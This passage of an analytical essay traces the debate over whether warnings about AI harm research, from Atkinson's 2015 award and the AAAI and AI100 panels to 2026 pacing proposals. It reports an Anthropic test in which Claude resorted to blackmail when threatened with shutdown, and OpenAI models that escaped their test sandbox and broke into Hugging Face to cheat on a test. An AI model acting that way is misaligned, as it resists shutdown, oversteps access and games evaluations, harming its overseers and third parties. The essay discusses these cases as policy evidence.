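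They added that AI had attracted more investment than ever during two years of heated debate about its dangers. Investment might have risen even faster without the warnings, but its rise shows that other factors mattered more. OpenAI is a more telling example, because Atkinson had expected frightened people to pay for restraining AI, and Musk, who was frightened, helped pay for building it. This should worry Russell and Tegmark too. If alarm prompts people to build advanced AI themselves, it may make AI less safe without reducing the field's funding.

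After a month-long public vote, ITIF gave the award to the alarmists, who had won 27 percent of the vote against nine other nominees. An open poll on a think tank's website is weak evidence of public opinion, especially when the winner's share is that small. In ITIF's announcement, Atkinson softened the charge, saying that Musk and Hawking were "of course not" Luddites themselves, but that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, which was "likely to erode support" for research. He found it ironic that hardly anybody had invested as much in AI as Musk, including in making it safe. Musk's investment was also a problem for Atkinson's theory, since Atkinson blamed him most for frightening investors.

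Atkinson set out the case at length in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future* (June 2016). He listed five fears that he considered myths: that AI will destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, spread bias and exterminate humanity. He argued that slowing AI in response would slow income growth and progress in health care. On extermination, he thought people would be lucky to get a machine "smart enough to make us a sandwich". His reasons were that computer chips were improving more slowly, that progress outside deep learning was modest, and that minds and machines are completely different systems. He also expected any machine as intelligent as a person to stay under control, because people would never build one unless it was largely safe.

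He proposed that governments assume AI will be fundamentally good and deal with risks "if and when they arise". He also called for much more public funding of AI research, including research on making AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent". He repeated the argument in the Huffington Post just before a White House discussion of AI.

His forecast of slow progress has held up poorly. Deep learning, which he set aside as the exception, produced the systems that people now argue about. That doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it weakens his main reason for calling the danger remote. His claim that people would build only safe machines is even weaker, because it assumes that builders can tell in advance whether a machine is safe, which Russell doubted.

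### Later versions of the complaint

Chris Bishop, a director at Microsoft Research, made a similar argument in 2016. According to IFLScience, he said that too much attention to Terminator-style stories might result in people "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". He thought AI was more likely to pick up harmful biases than to end humanity. He also dismissed Hawking's warnings as too far-sighted, because he found it "very difficult to predict where technology goes in 10 years". But if nobody can predict technology ten years ahead, nobody can be sure that dangerous machines are more than ten years away.

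Etzioni's charge of Luddism and Zuckerberg's remark about safer cars are similar arguments, but Zuckerberg's is stronger because he identifies the people who would lose. If self-driving cars would prevent deaths, anyone who delays them is accountable for the people who die in the meantime. Whether public warnings delay such cars is a separate question.

After Hinton and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, ITIF's David Moschella restated the case in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023). He complained that the statement left out AI's benefits and seemed certain to "trouble the public". He had first assumed that the signatories saw something he didn't, but their interviews didn't persuade him. The statement compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but Moschella preferred to compare AI to climate change because he expected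 its risks to build up slowly and leave time for a gradual response. This comparison fits poorly with his call for less alarm, since many people think the gradual response to climate change has been too slow.

#### Huang in 2026

Jensen Huang has made the complaint most often in 2026. On a podcast in January, he said that pessimism scares people away from investing in safer AI and that 90% of the messages about AI are gloomy, TechSpot reported. He also worried about legislation, saying on the same podcast that "Doomer messages causes policy", according to Landymore's *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*, though he granted that the doomers say many sensible things.

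Atkinson thought money for research on controlling AI would survive the panic, while Huang thinks fear keeps money away from safer AI as well. Huang's view makes sense if safety comes mostly from improving the product. At a G20 event in September, he compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. But car makers could learn from crashes because no single crash threatened the rest of the world.

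Jensen Huang's tone grew harsher during the year. Asked at Nvidia's technology conference in March how Anthropic could have handled its contract talks with the Pentagon better, he called the desire to warn people "really terrific" but distinguished warning from scaring, Bloomberg Government reported. By July he thought people who wanted to warn the world about AI's capabilities had done so. "I think it's been achieved", he said in an interview quoted in Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear*. In September he called the warnings of Altman and Amodei "irresponsible", according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He still considered safety concerns legitimate and wanted companies to put engineers to work on them.

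Huang also attacked numerical estimates of the risk. Hinton had put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang replied that this was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions "are hurtful". Hinton largely agrees that the estimate lacks a scientific basis, having called estimates like his a "wild guess". But Huang had just put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%, and if there is too little evidence to support Hinton's estimate, the same objection applies to his own.

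#### Ng's letters

Ng, who once compared the fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, now worries about the effects of public fear of AI. In an undated letter to his readers, *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, he described three ways public distrust slows the field: people adopt AI late, communities block projects such as a Google data centre in Indiana, and angry voters support restrictive laws. He blamed much of the distrust on AI companies that had compared their products to nuclear weapons.

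One of Ng's examples shows how fairly ordinary safety research can cause alarm. Researchers at Anthropic, looking for vulnerabilities, had worked hard to construct a situation in which Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with being shut down. Ng complained that news reports left many people thinking the model had done this without much prompting. If he is right, avoiding frightening language would not be enough to protect AI's reputation, because a test can lead to scary headlines even if researchers describe it calmly. To prevent that, researchers would have to stop publishing such tests, which Ng doesn't want.

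In March 2026, Ng (2026) objected in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* to organised groups that survey the public to find messages that turn people against AI, whether or not the groups believe them. He said he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He feared rules that would hold back AI as exaggerated fears had held back nuclear power, and he supported a White House proposal to stop individual states from limiting AI development.

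Ng's own evidence weakens the argument as it applies to AI's long-term effects. He reported that a British study of messages against AI had found warnings of human extinction largely ineffective, while warnings about war, the environment, jobs and harm to children moved people more. If so, the opposition he fears comes mostly from complaints about AI's present or near-term harms, and not discussing superintelligence would do little to reduce it.

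Amodei has denied that warnings from AI leaders are the main cause of the public's hostility. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, he blamed decades of distrust of companies and governments. That distrust would explain why people dislike AI even if they never think about extinction. He doubted that a cheerful advertising campaign would help, and thought the industry would win people over by "actually curing cancer" rather than promising to. However, Amodei has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that clears him.

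### What a delay would cost

The third premise is plausible in general but hard to quantify. In testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Thierer (2024) cited forecasts that AI could add trillions of dollars to global economic activity. Such forecasts estimate what AI may be worth, but not how much of that value a given warning would delay.

A critic of alarm would also need to know how much a loss of funding slows progress and whether the field later catches up. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year and add $2 trillion a year to the world economy. Suppose also that alarm cuts research funding by a tenth for five years and that progress slows in proportion, leaving the field six months behind. If it never catches up, every later benefit arrives six months late, and the world loses half a year of the full benefits, or 500,000 lives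 and $1 trillion.

This is a terrible loss, but the alarm may also have made extinction slightly less likely. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by 1 in 16,000 would save 500,000 lives on average, as many as were lost to the delay. The table repeats this calculation for other assumptions and leaves out the money.

| Invented assumptions | Delay | Deaths not prevented | Fall in extinction risk that would save as many lives |
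|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents 1 million deaths a year; funding falls by a tenth for five years | 6 months | 500,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| The same, but companies replace half of the lost money | 3 months | 250,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| AI prevents 10 million deaths a year; a ban stops all progress for ten years | 10 years | 100 million | 1 in 80 |

Suppose the risk of extinction was 1% before any warnings. In the first row, the warnings would prevent more deaths than they caused if they removed just over 1/160 of that risk. In the third row, the ban would cause more deaths than it prevented even if it removed the risk completely. So mild alarm that costs a little funding is much easier to justify than alarm that leads to a long ban.

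The size of the danger matters just as much. If the original risk was 1 in 100,000, even warnings that eliminated it would not make up for a six-month delay. Atkinson would presumably have chosen a number like that. With such a number, his conclusion follows, but only because of the fourth premise.

The philosopher Don Howard distrusts this whole way of reasoning. He argues in *Apocalyptomania* that if people assign infinite negative value to extinction, then any chance of it, however slight, outweighs every possible benefit, and nobody should ever build anything that carries such a chance. The table avoids infinity by counting only people alive today. Counting everyone who might ever live would bring back something close to Howard's problem, because even a tiny chance of losing so many people would outweigh a great many deaths now. His objection is a good reason to distrust arguments that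 hold however small the probability is, but it has less force against someone who thinks the risk is several percent.

Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 16,000 in the risk of extinction, or even be sure that warnings lower the risk at all. Warnings would raise the risk if they mainly persuaded rich people to start AI companies. The critics would then be right to object to alarm, though not because of its effect on funding.

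### Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm

Each side has accused the other of speaking out for financial gain. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when AI develops at full speed. But Hong (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* that it would also sell chips for defending against rogue AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In September 2026 Nvidia released a safety platform with two main parts. One confines an agent to an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks, and the other runs on separate hardware and stops an agent that tries to get out. Nvidia said the platform could have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nvidia can therefore profit when fear of AI makes people buy things, though it would lose if that fear made them stop building AI.

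Huang has another business reason to dislike Amodei's warnings. Anthropic has argued for tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia and Anthropic have quarrelled publicly about this.

Huang in turn says that AI companies asking for regulation are "deeply conflicted". Ng accuses big AI companies of exaggerating danger to block open-source projects, whose free products compete with theirs. Ng's accusation is plausible, since a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one. But Huang's account has changed. In January he criticised companies for requesting more regulation, and in September he said they were really asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have". These charges are consistent only if the new rules would replace stricter old ones. He also said in September that the warnings must have "ulterior reasons", but that he didn't know what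 these were.

Ng also has a stake in the debate, since he recommends AI training to help reduce public distrust and his company, DeepLearning.AI, provides such training.

Safety researchers might exaggerate danger to win grants. Atkinson's exception for money spent on control implies that they would gain from a panic even while the rest of the field suffered. On the 2015 panel, Russell was among the most worried speakers and Veloso among the least, though both held grants from the Future of Life Institute. Two people are too few to settle the question, but the institute evidently didn't require its grantees to be alarmed.

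Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a broader charge, about power rather than funding. It argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work" and have drawn the attention of regulators in several countries towards hypothetical future systems. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that regulators are wrong to focus on those systems.

Doubt can also be a political tool. From the 1950s, tobacco companies encouraged the idea that science had not settled whether smoking causes cancer, because regulation is harder to justify when the science is unsettled. Fossil fuel companies later did something similar with global warming. AI companies would find this even easier, because superintelligent machines don't exist yet and can't be tested, and many of the experts best placed to judge the danger work for companies that would be regulated. Some university researchers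 have a milder reason to play down superintelligence, because they remember earlier AI winters and fear that grand predictions of any kind will lead to another.

But motive is a bad guide to whether a claim is true. ExxonMobil paid both for scientists who confirmed the science of climate change and for publicity campaigns that cast doubt on it. Its interests couldn't show which to believe, so people worked that out from the evidence about the climate. Almost everyone who knows much about AI could also be suspected of a motive, because they earn a living from building it, studying it or warning about it.

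Attacks on motive or character also make it harder to change anyone's mind. Etzioni published a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump and later apologised, writing that "we should refrain from ad hominem attacks". A subtler version treats disagreement as a problem to fix. Yampolskiy (2021), who takes the risk seriously, classified the kinds of scepticism about it, looked for their causes and suggested ways to reduce such scepticism among AI researchers. Sceptics could as easily do the same to believers, but neither exercise would show how dangerous AI is.

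A speaker's motive matters more when outsiders can't check the claim themselves. Nvidia's claim that its software could have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face deserves some suspicion until someone independent has tested it. Readers don't have to trust Huang as much when he claims that fear keeps investors away, because anyone can look at what investors did.

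## Attempts to study the long term without causing alarm

Atkinson and Russell both wanted research on AI's risks, and their quarrel in 2015 was mostly about how people should discuss those risks in public. Some leading researchers had already tried to avoid this quarrel. They thought the profession should study the long term itself, alongside more immediate problems, and calmly tell everyone else what it found. They expected that experts would then notice real dangers early and could correct mistaken fears before these did harm.

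Asking experts to study the long term without causing alarm gives each side most of what it wants, as long as the experts find nothing frightening. It is less clear what they should do if they disagree, or if an honest answer would alarm people. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research started two such projects that are now old enough to judge: a panel that met in 2009 and a study meant to last at least a hundred years.

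### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Horvitz set up the panel in 2008 as president of AAAI, by then renamed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It was partly a reply to excitement among people who didn't do AI research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was promising a "singularity", in which self-improving machines would transform human life, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found the same prospect unnerving. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz compared such ideas to the Rapture and said that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement".

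AAAI asked the panel to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, to respond to fears about losing control of them, and to suggest what researchers could do in advance. It had 25 members, counting Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Ng, Etzioni, Veloso and Dietterich were members, but Kurzweil and Joy were not, although the panel was going to assess views like theirs. The members worked in three subgroups:

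- David McAllester's group considered the pace of progress, intelligence explosions and loss of control.
- Milind Tambe's group considered disruptive advances that might come sooner, and problems such as privacy and crime.
- David Waltz's group considered ethics and law, such as who should pay when a machine's decision does harm.

After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the members met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), which the chairs published that August, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. The members still agreed that researchers should do more to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do, so that fewer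 of its actions surprise them. McAllester's group also suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and directing attention to shorter-term problems.

These recommendations are hard to reconcile. Some members wanted research to define an intelligence explosion properly, partly because this would help to show how likely one was, but the group proposed to tell the public that it was unlikely before anyone had done that research. The group also wanted scientists to share reasons for comfort, but its report gives few beyond the remark that AI had progressed gracefully and, in the opinion of many in the field, disappointingly slowly. In 2009 that was a fair reason to expect nothing dramatic soon, but it was weak evidence about the long term.

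The panel was more cautious about crime. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case of anyone using AI to make malicious software that learns about its victims, but the panel favoured research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Russell makes the same argument about lead time, but computer scientists found criminal use of AI easier to imagine than the danger he described.

#### What the chairs took from 1975

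Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar mainly because it is a lovely place for a meeting, but also because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. They took from the biologists the idea that scientists share responsibility for how their work affects society. They also wanted to write a report as crisp and digestible as the 1975 one, for both scientists and the public.

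They said the similarity ended there, because the biologists were dealing with an urgent problem and had recently stopped some of their own experiments over it. Nobody in AI had stopped any work, and the sense of urgency behind the AI panel came largely from non-experts. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, gave the AI researchers a different reason to speak early. He told The New York Times that once the sides become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food, "people talk right past each other". On this view, scientists need lead time to earn the public's trust as well as to solve technical problems.

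#### Disagreement behind the reassurance

McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that recommended reassuring the public, himself expected a singularity. Lance (2009), in *The Singularity*, a post on a computational complexity blog, reported a conversation in which McAllester said that it might come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected computers first to become easy to talk to, which has since happened, and later to start a chain reaction by building better versions of themselves.

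Readers of the interim report alone would not have guessed that he thought this. The report's "overall" scepticism is compatible with one or two dissenters, but it doesn't say who dissented or how strongly. Seven years later, Horvitz's slides about the panel, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), listed "Differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" among the panel's findings, which is more informative than the summary the public got in 2009. The programme in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists six members who were to brief other AI researchers that July, including the chairs of the other two subgroups but not McAllester. There may be an innocent reason for his absence, such as a scheduling conflict.

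The panel also failed to control its press coverage. It had met in private, and the newspaper article came out in July, before the interim report. The article correctly said that the researchers mostly discounted superintelligence. But the headline said that scientists worried machines might outsmart people, and the caption under a picture of a robot plugging itself in read "Servant now, master later?" Lance thought the article sounded like bad science fiction. As with Anthropic's blackmail test, the headline was more alarming than the researchers were, and the panel had made this easier by publishing nothing first.

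The final report seems never to have appeared. The New York Times expected it before the end of 2009, and in August of that year Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel had not yet issued it. In 2026, AAAI's page about the panel still offered only a report from the chairs, slides and the newspaper article.

A year of careful discussion didn't bring the members to a common view of the long term, though it may have made their disagreements more polite. Ng and Etzioni later became two of the best-known critics of alarm, while Dietterich and Veloso took safety grants that Musk had helped fund. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University had gone into the meeting thinking that Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off, and he came out wanting to speak up more, particularly about the vast amounts of data that others collect on people's private lives.

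### A study meant to last a century

Horvitz concluded that a single panel couldn't address so many questions. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes its successor, usually called AI100, which Stanford University agreed in June 2014 to host. A standing committee recruits a new panel every five years to assess AI and its effects on society, and an endowment is supposed to fund this work for as long as Stanford exists. The repetition is the best part of the design, because later panels can publicly correct earlier ones.

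In his memo, Horvitz proposed 18 topics, from privacy and warfare to the philosophy of mind. One was loss of control. He asked whether such an outcome is possible, how it might come about, and what research would make it less likely, and he noted that work on proving what autonomous systems will do would be relevant. Under another topic, he asked how anxiety about losing control, which some people considered premature, might slow or shut down research that would help humanity. Atkinson made a similar argument a year later, but Horvitz posed it as a question for the study to answer.

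Elsewhere in the memo, Horvitz leaned towards an answer. He wrote that slow adoption of AI in hospitals and other settings was already causing deaths, and that such delays would probably continue to matter more than the concerns some people had voiced. He also wrote that "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and that studies could reduce them either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make those outcomes less likely. He left out a third possibility, that a study might find a serious danger and no good remedy, in which case an honest report would make people more anxious.

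#### The 2016 report

The first AI100 panel had 17 members. Five of them, including Etzioni and Peter Stone, the chair, had belonged to the AAAI panel, as had four of the seven people on the standing committee. This overlap kept some continuity between the projects, but AI100 therefore can't count as an independent check on the AAAI panel.

The committee asked the panel to consider a typical North American city in 2030, and left out military uses of AI. The study was meant to cover a century, but it therefore began with the next 15 years and with subjects such as transport, health care and schools. This was a reasonable way to produce something useful, but it gave the panel little basis for judging superhuman machines.

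AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It said that no one had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to soon. It also warned that if society approached AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps would slow AI's development or drive it underground, and impede work on making it safe and reliable.

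This warning goes further than Atkinson's. He expected money for controlling AI to survive a panic, but the panel thought that safety research would suffer too. Secret development would indeed be hard for outside safety researchers to examine. But the panel's summary gives no example of fear having this effect, and Musk's fear had led him to help pay for safety research the year before. The panel also wanted governments to spend more on research into AI's fairness, security, privacy and effects on society. Legislators who were a little worried might well be more willing to fund it.

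#### Russell's criticism

Russell was particularly annoyed by the claim in the report's overview that no "race of superhuman robots" like those in films was on the horizon, "or probably even possible". In his 2019 article, he wrote that, as far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before claimed in public that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the claim to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He said the report gave "no arguments or evidence whatever", and he found it odd to defend AI by saying that it would never succeed.

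The sentence is ambiguous, and Russell chose the reading that was worst for the panel. The panel may have meant to rule out only a "race" of robots out of a film, which is much stranger than a machine that does intellectual work better than people. But the report was written primarily for the general public, who were unlikely to draw this distinction. If Russell's reading is right, the sentence also misrepresents the views of AI researchers. Those whom Grace and colleagues surveyed that year gave superhuman machines an even chance of arriving within decades. Horvitz may have noticed the problem. His slides of December 2016 quote the reassurance that AI is no imminent threat, but not the claim about what is possible.

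Russell suspected that the panel's main motive was tribalism, an instinct to "circle the wagons" when outsiders seem to attack AI. He had no direct evidence for this, but the 2014 memo offers a little support. It shows that before the panel met, the study's founder was concerned that anxiety could slow AI research, though he also clearly wanted somebody to study loss of control. Several panel members also had ordinary reasons for doubting that superhuman machines were near. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing people. Russell replied that it might understand and not care, because avoiding trouble was not part of its objective.

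### Joining near-term and long-term work

The AAAI panel put near-term and long-term problems in separate subgroups, and researchers have often divided themselves the same way. Between 2018 and 2020, several of them argued that this division was a mistake. If the same work helps with both kinds of problem, people who worry about superintelligence can get much of what they want without frightening anyone.

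In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, proposed a truce between the two factions, which he called presentists and futurists. He thought their disagreement mattered less than the one between researchers who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and those who want it to benefit society. He wanted presentists and futurists to work together to promote social benefit. They could encourage more researchers to care about the effects of their work, develop techniques that make any AI more beneficial, and support policies that apply to all AI. He advised them to emphasise near-term AI in many cases, because researchers and policymakers were more interested in it.

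Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made a similar case in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* (2019), arguing that the connections between the two deserved more attention. For example, if a government sets up an agency to inspect the AI that hospitals use now, it will have inspectors with some experience when more dangerous systems arrive, rather than having to train them in a hurry.

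Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels themselves in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They argued that people use "near-term" and "long-term" for four different distinctions:

- Capabilities: whether the work concerns today's systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects or lasting ones.
- Certainty: whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
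- Extremity: whether the work covers harms of every size or mainly the most extreme.

A project can be near-term in one of these ways and long-term in another. For example, a study of how today's recommendation software affects democracy over several decades would involve current machines but lasting effects. Two people who argue about whether the "long term" deserves money may therefore mean different things by it, and might agree if they said which they meant.

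These proposals work best where near-term and long-term problems overlap, as with the verification research that the AAAI panel recommended and the four technical problems in the 2015 research agenda. Some problems overlap much less. A bank can check whether its software treats loan applicants fairly by looking at the software's decisions. People overseeing a machine far more capable than they are may be unable to tell whether its answers are right, so the bank's method won't help them much. Someone who thinks this is the problem most likely to kill everyone won't be satisfied with the side benefits of research on loan software. Money is also limited, so a funder who fully accepts Baum's proposal still has to decide which project to pay for.

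Emphasising near-term problems has another drawback. If researchers justify work on controlling superhuman machines by its benefits for self-driving cars, legislators may fund it without learning why the researchers consider it urgent. They could then cut its funding as soon as the cars work.

### Informing the public or protecting the field

People learn from an expert's tone as well as from the words. A calm tone helps listeners understand a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but it may leave them thinking the chance is close to zero when experts put it at 5%, as in Soares's example on the 2015 panel. Calm reassurance therefore informs people only if it matches what the experts believe, how much they disagree, and how good their reasons are.

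Most of the panel's members seem to have believed the reassurance of 2009, and AI was then weak enough to make it reasonable. But it left the public unaware of the disagreement and most of the reasoning. The reassurance of 2016 informed the public even less well, because it made a claim about what was possible that a study of cities in 2030 could not support. Both reports also recommended research on making AI safe or secure, which would be strange if their authors had wanted only to protect the field. They seem to have wanted to inform people as well, and to have assumed that the two aims would never conflict.

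The later AI100 panels gave up much of the reassurance. The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, appeared in 2021. Its chair, Michael Littman, told The Brown Daily Herald (*AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, 2021) that it reflected a shift in public conversation from excitement to concern about whether people use AI fairly and ethically. Stanford HAI, which administers the study, said in *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* that the field had to pay attention to everyday uses of AI and to the ways people were abusing it. The panel was more worried than before, but mostly about harms that AI was already causing.

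That panel did not foresee ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the following year. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the chair of the third panel, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, asked in a November 2026 talk why the field's insiders had underestimated how far they could get by making language models bigger. This is a problem for anyone who wants experts to correct the public's expectations, since the experts' own expectations were too low. Experts have also expected too much, as the disappointments that AAAI's members feared in 1984 showed. A panel that gave a range of forecasts, with the reasons for each, would be wrong less often than one that gave only its overall impression.

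Wooldridge's panel published its report on 10 November 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists all 12 of the report's main conclusions, including that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". One example in the report is the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), two OpenAI models left the isolated environment where the company was testing them and entered Hugging Face's servers to cheat on the test, although nobody had told them to.

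The 2026 break-in doesn't prove the earlier panels wrong. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards off, and cheating on a test is very different from having self-sustaining goals. The AAAI panel doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, and they haven't. The break-in also can't refute the claim by AI100's first panel that there was no imminent threat in 2016, and it has little bearing on whether superhuman robots are possible. But a reader reassured by either report would not have expected an AI company's models to break into another company by 2026, and might reasonably ask what else the experts had thought too fanciful to discuss.

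The AAAI panel's advice on less exotic problems has aged much better. In 2009 its members wondered what a criminal could do with software that imitates a human voice. Infobae reports that criminals now use cloned voices for fraud and extortion, and that the third AI100 panel attributes to AI much of the recent rise in American losses from internet crime, which reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. Waltz's group also discussed machines that seem to care about people but feel nothing, which were still experimental in 2009. The new report warns about toys and chatbots that simulate affection for children. The AAAI panel thought well about the future when it treated a problem as worth preparing for, but did less well with the problem that it mainly wanted people to stop worrying about.

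AI100's view of the public has also changed. In 2009 McAllester's group wanted to educate people outside the field. Sheila McIlraith, another member of the AAAI panel, now chairs the committee that oversees AI100. AI100's latest report criticizes how little say the public has had in how companies develop and use AI, and calls for society to treat AI's direction as a collective choice. This is a significant concession, because people who have a choice may decide to slow AI down, which the first panel feared they would do out of suspicion.

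Governments have since set up their own expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. The panel's mandate is to record where scientists agree and disagree, without recommending policies. Under the same mandate in 2009, someone would have had to record McAllester's views. The mandate leaves governments to decide what to do when scientists disagree.

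## The case for slowing AI research on purpose

In 2015, when accused of endangering AI research, Russell and Tegmark could reply that they did not want to slow it. Many people who warn about AI now do want to slow it. Since 2023 they have asked companies to stop training certain systems, or asked governments to make them stop. Critics who object that these warnings might slow AI therefore have to show that slower progress would do more harm than good.

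### What people have asked for

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute made the first well-known request in March 2023. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety rules, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't pause. Russell and Bengio both signed, and Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter ended with a play on the phrase "AI winter", calling for "a long AI summer" instead of an unprepared rush into fall.

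The leading laboratories carried on training. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for technical research, but a weaker one to the pause that the signatories proposed. Companies can agree on rules and inspections before they have a dangerous model, and three years later Amodei was still asking for both.

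In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would have no time limit and would be "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this was a call for a global ban, not another temporary pause. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. But the statement is a single sentence and doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, who would decide that scientists agree, or whether a company may keep improving its models until one turns out to be superintelligent.

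In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that asked for much less. "Pacing the Frontier" urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Russell's argument about lead time applies here too, because governments can't check whether a foreign laboratory has slowed down until somebody has worked out how. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying that "at some point in the future" AI development may speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. The blogger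 Zvi reproduced its statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

For Amodei that point had come by September. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

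1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei set no date for slowing down or speeding up again, but thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He said that pacing does not mean halting training. Altman agreed with him and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Musk's support was more qualified. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could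 keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would prevent customers from misusing a model, but it would do little about the danger that had alarmed Amodei, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests.

#### The proposals of November

Amodei (2026) became more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next ones, though it could use it for safety work immediately. An expert agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training of models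 that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei gives no values for these thresholds.

Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Reuters' observation that this is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei could reply that a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, whereas a law would make them wait too.

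OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Laboratories can measure perplexity with few resources, but it is only indirect evidence of what a model could do to the world, which is presumably why OpenAI also wants other tests.

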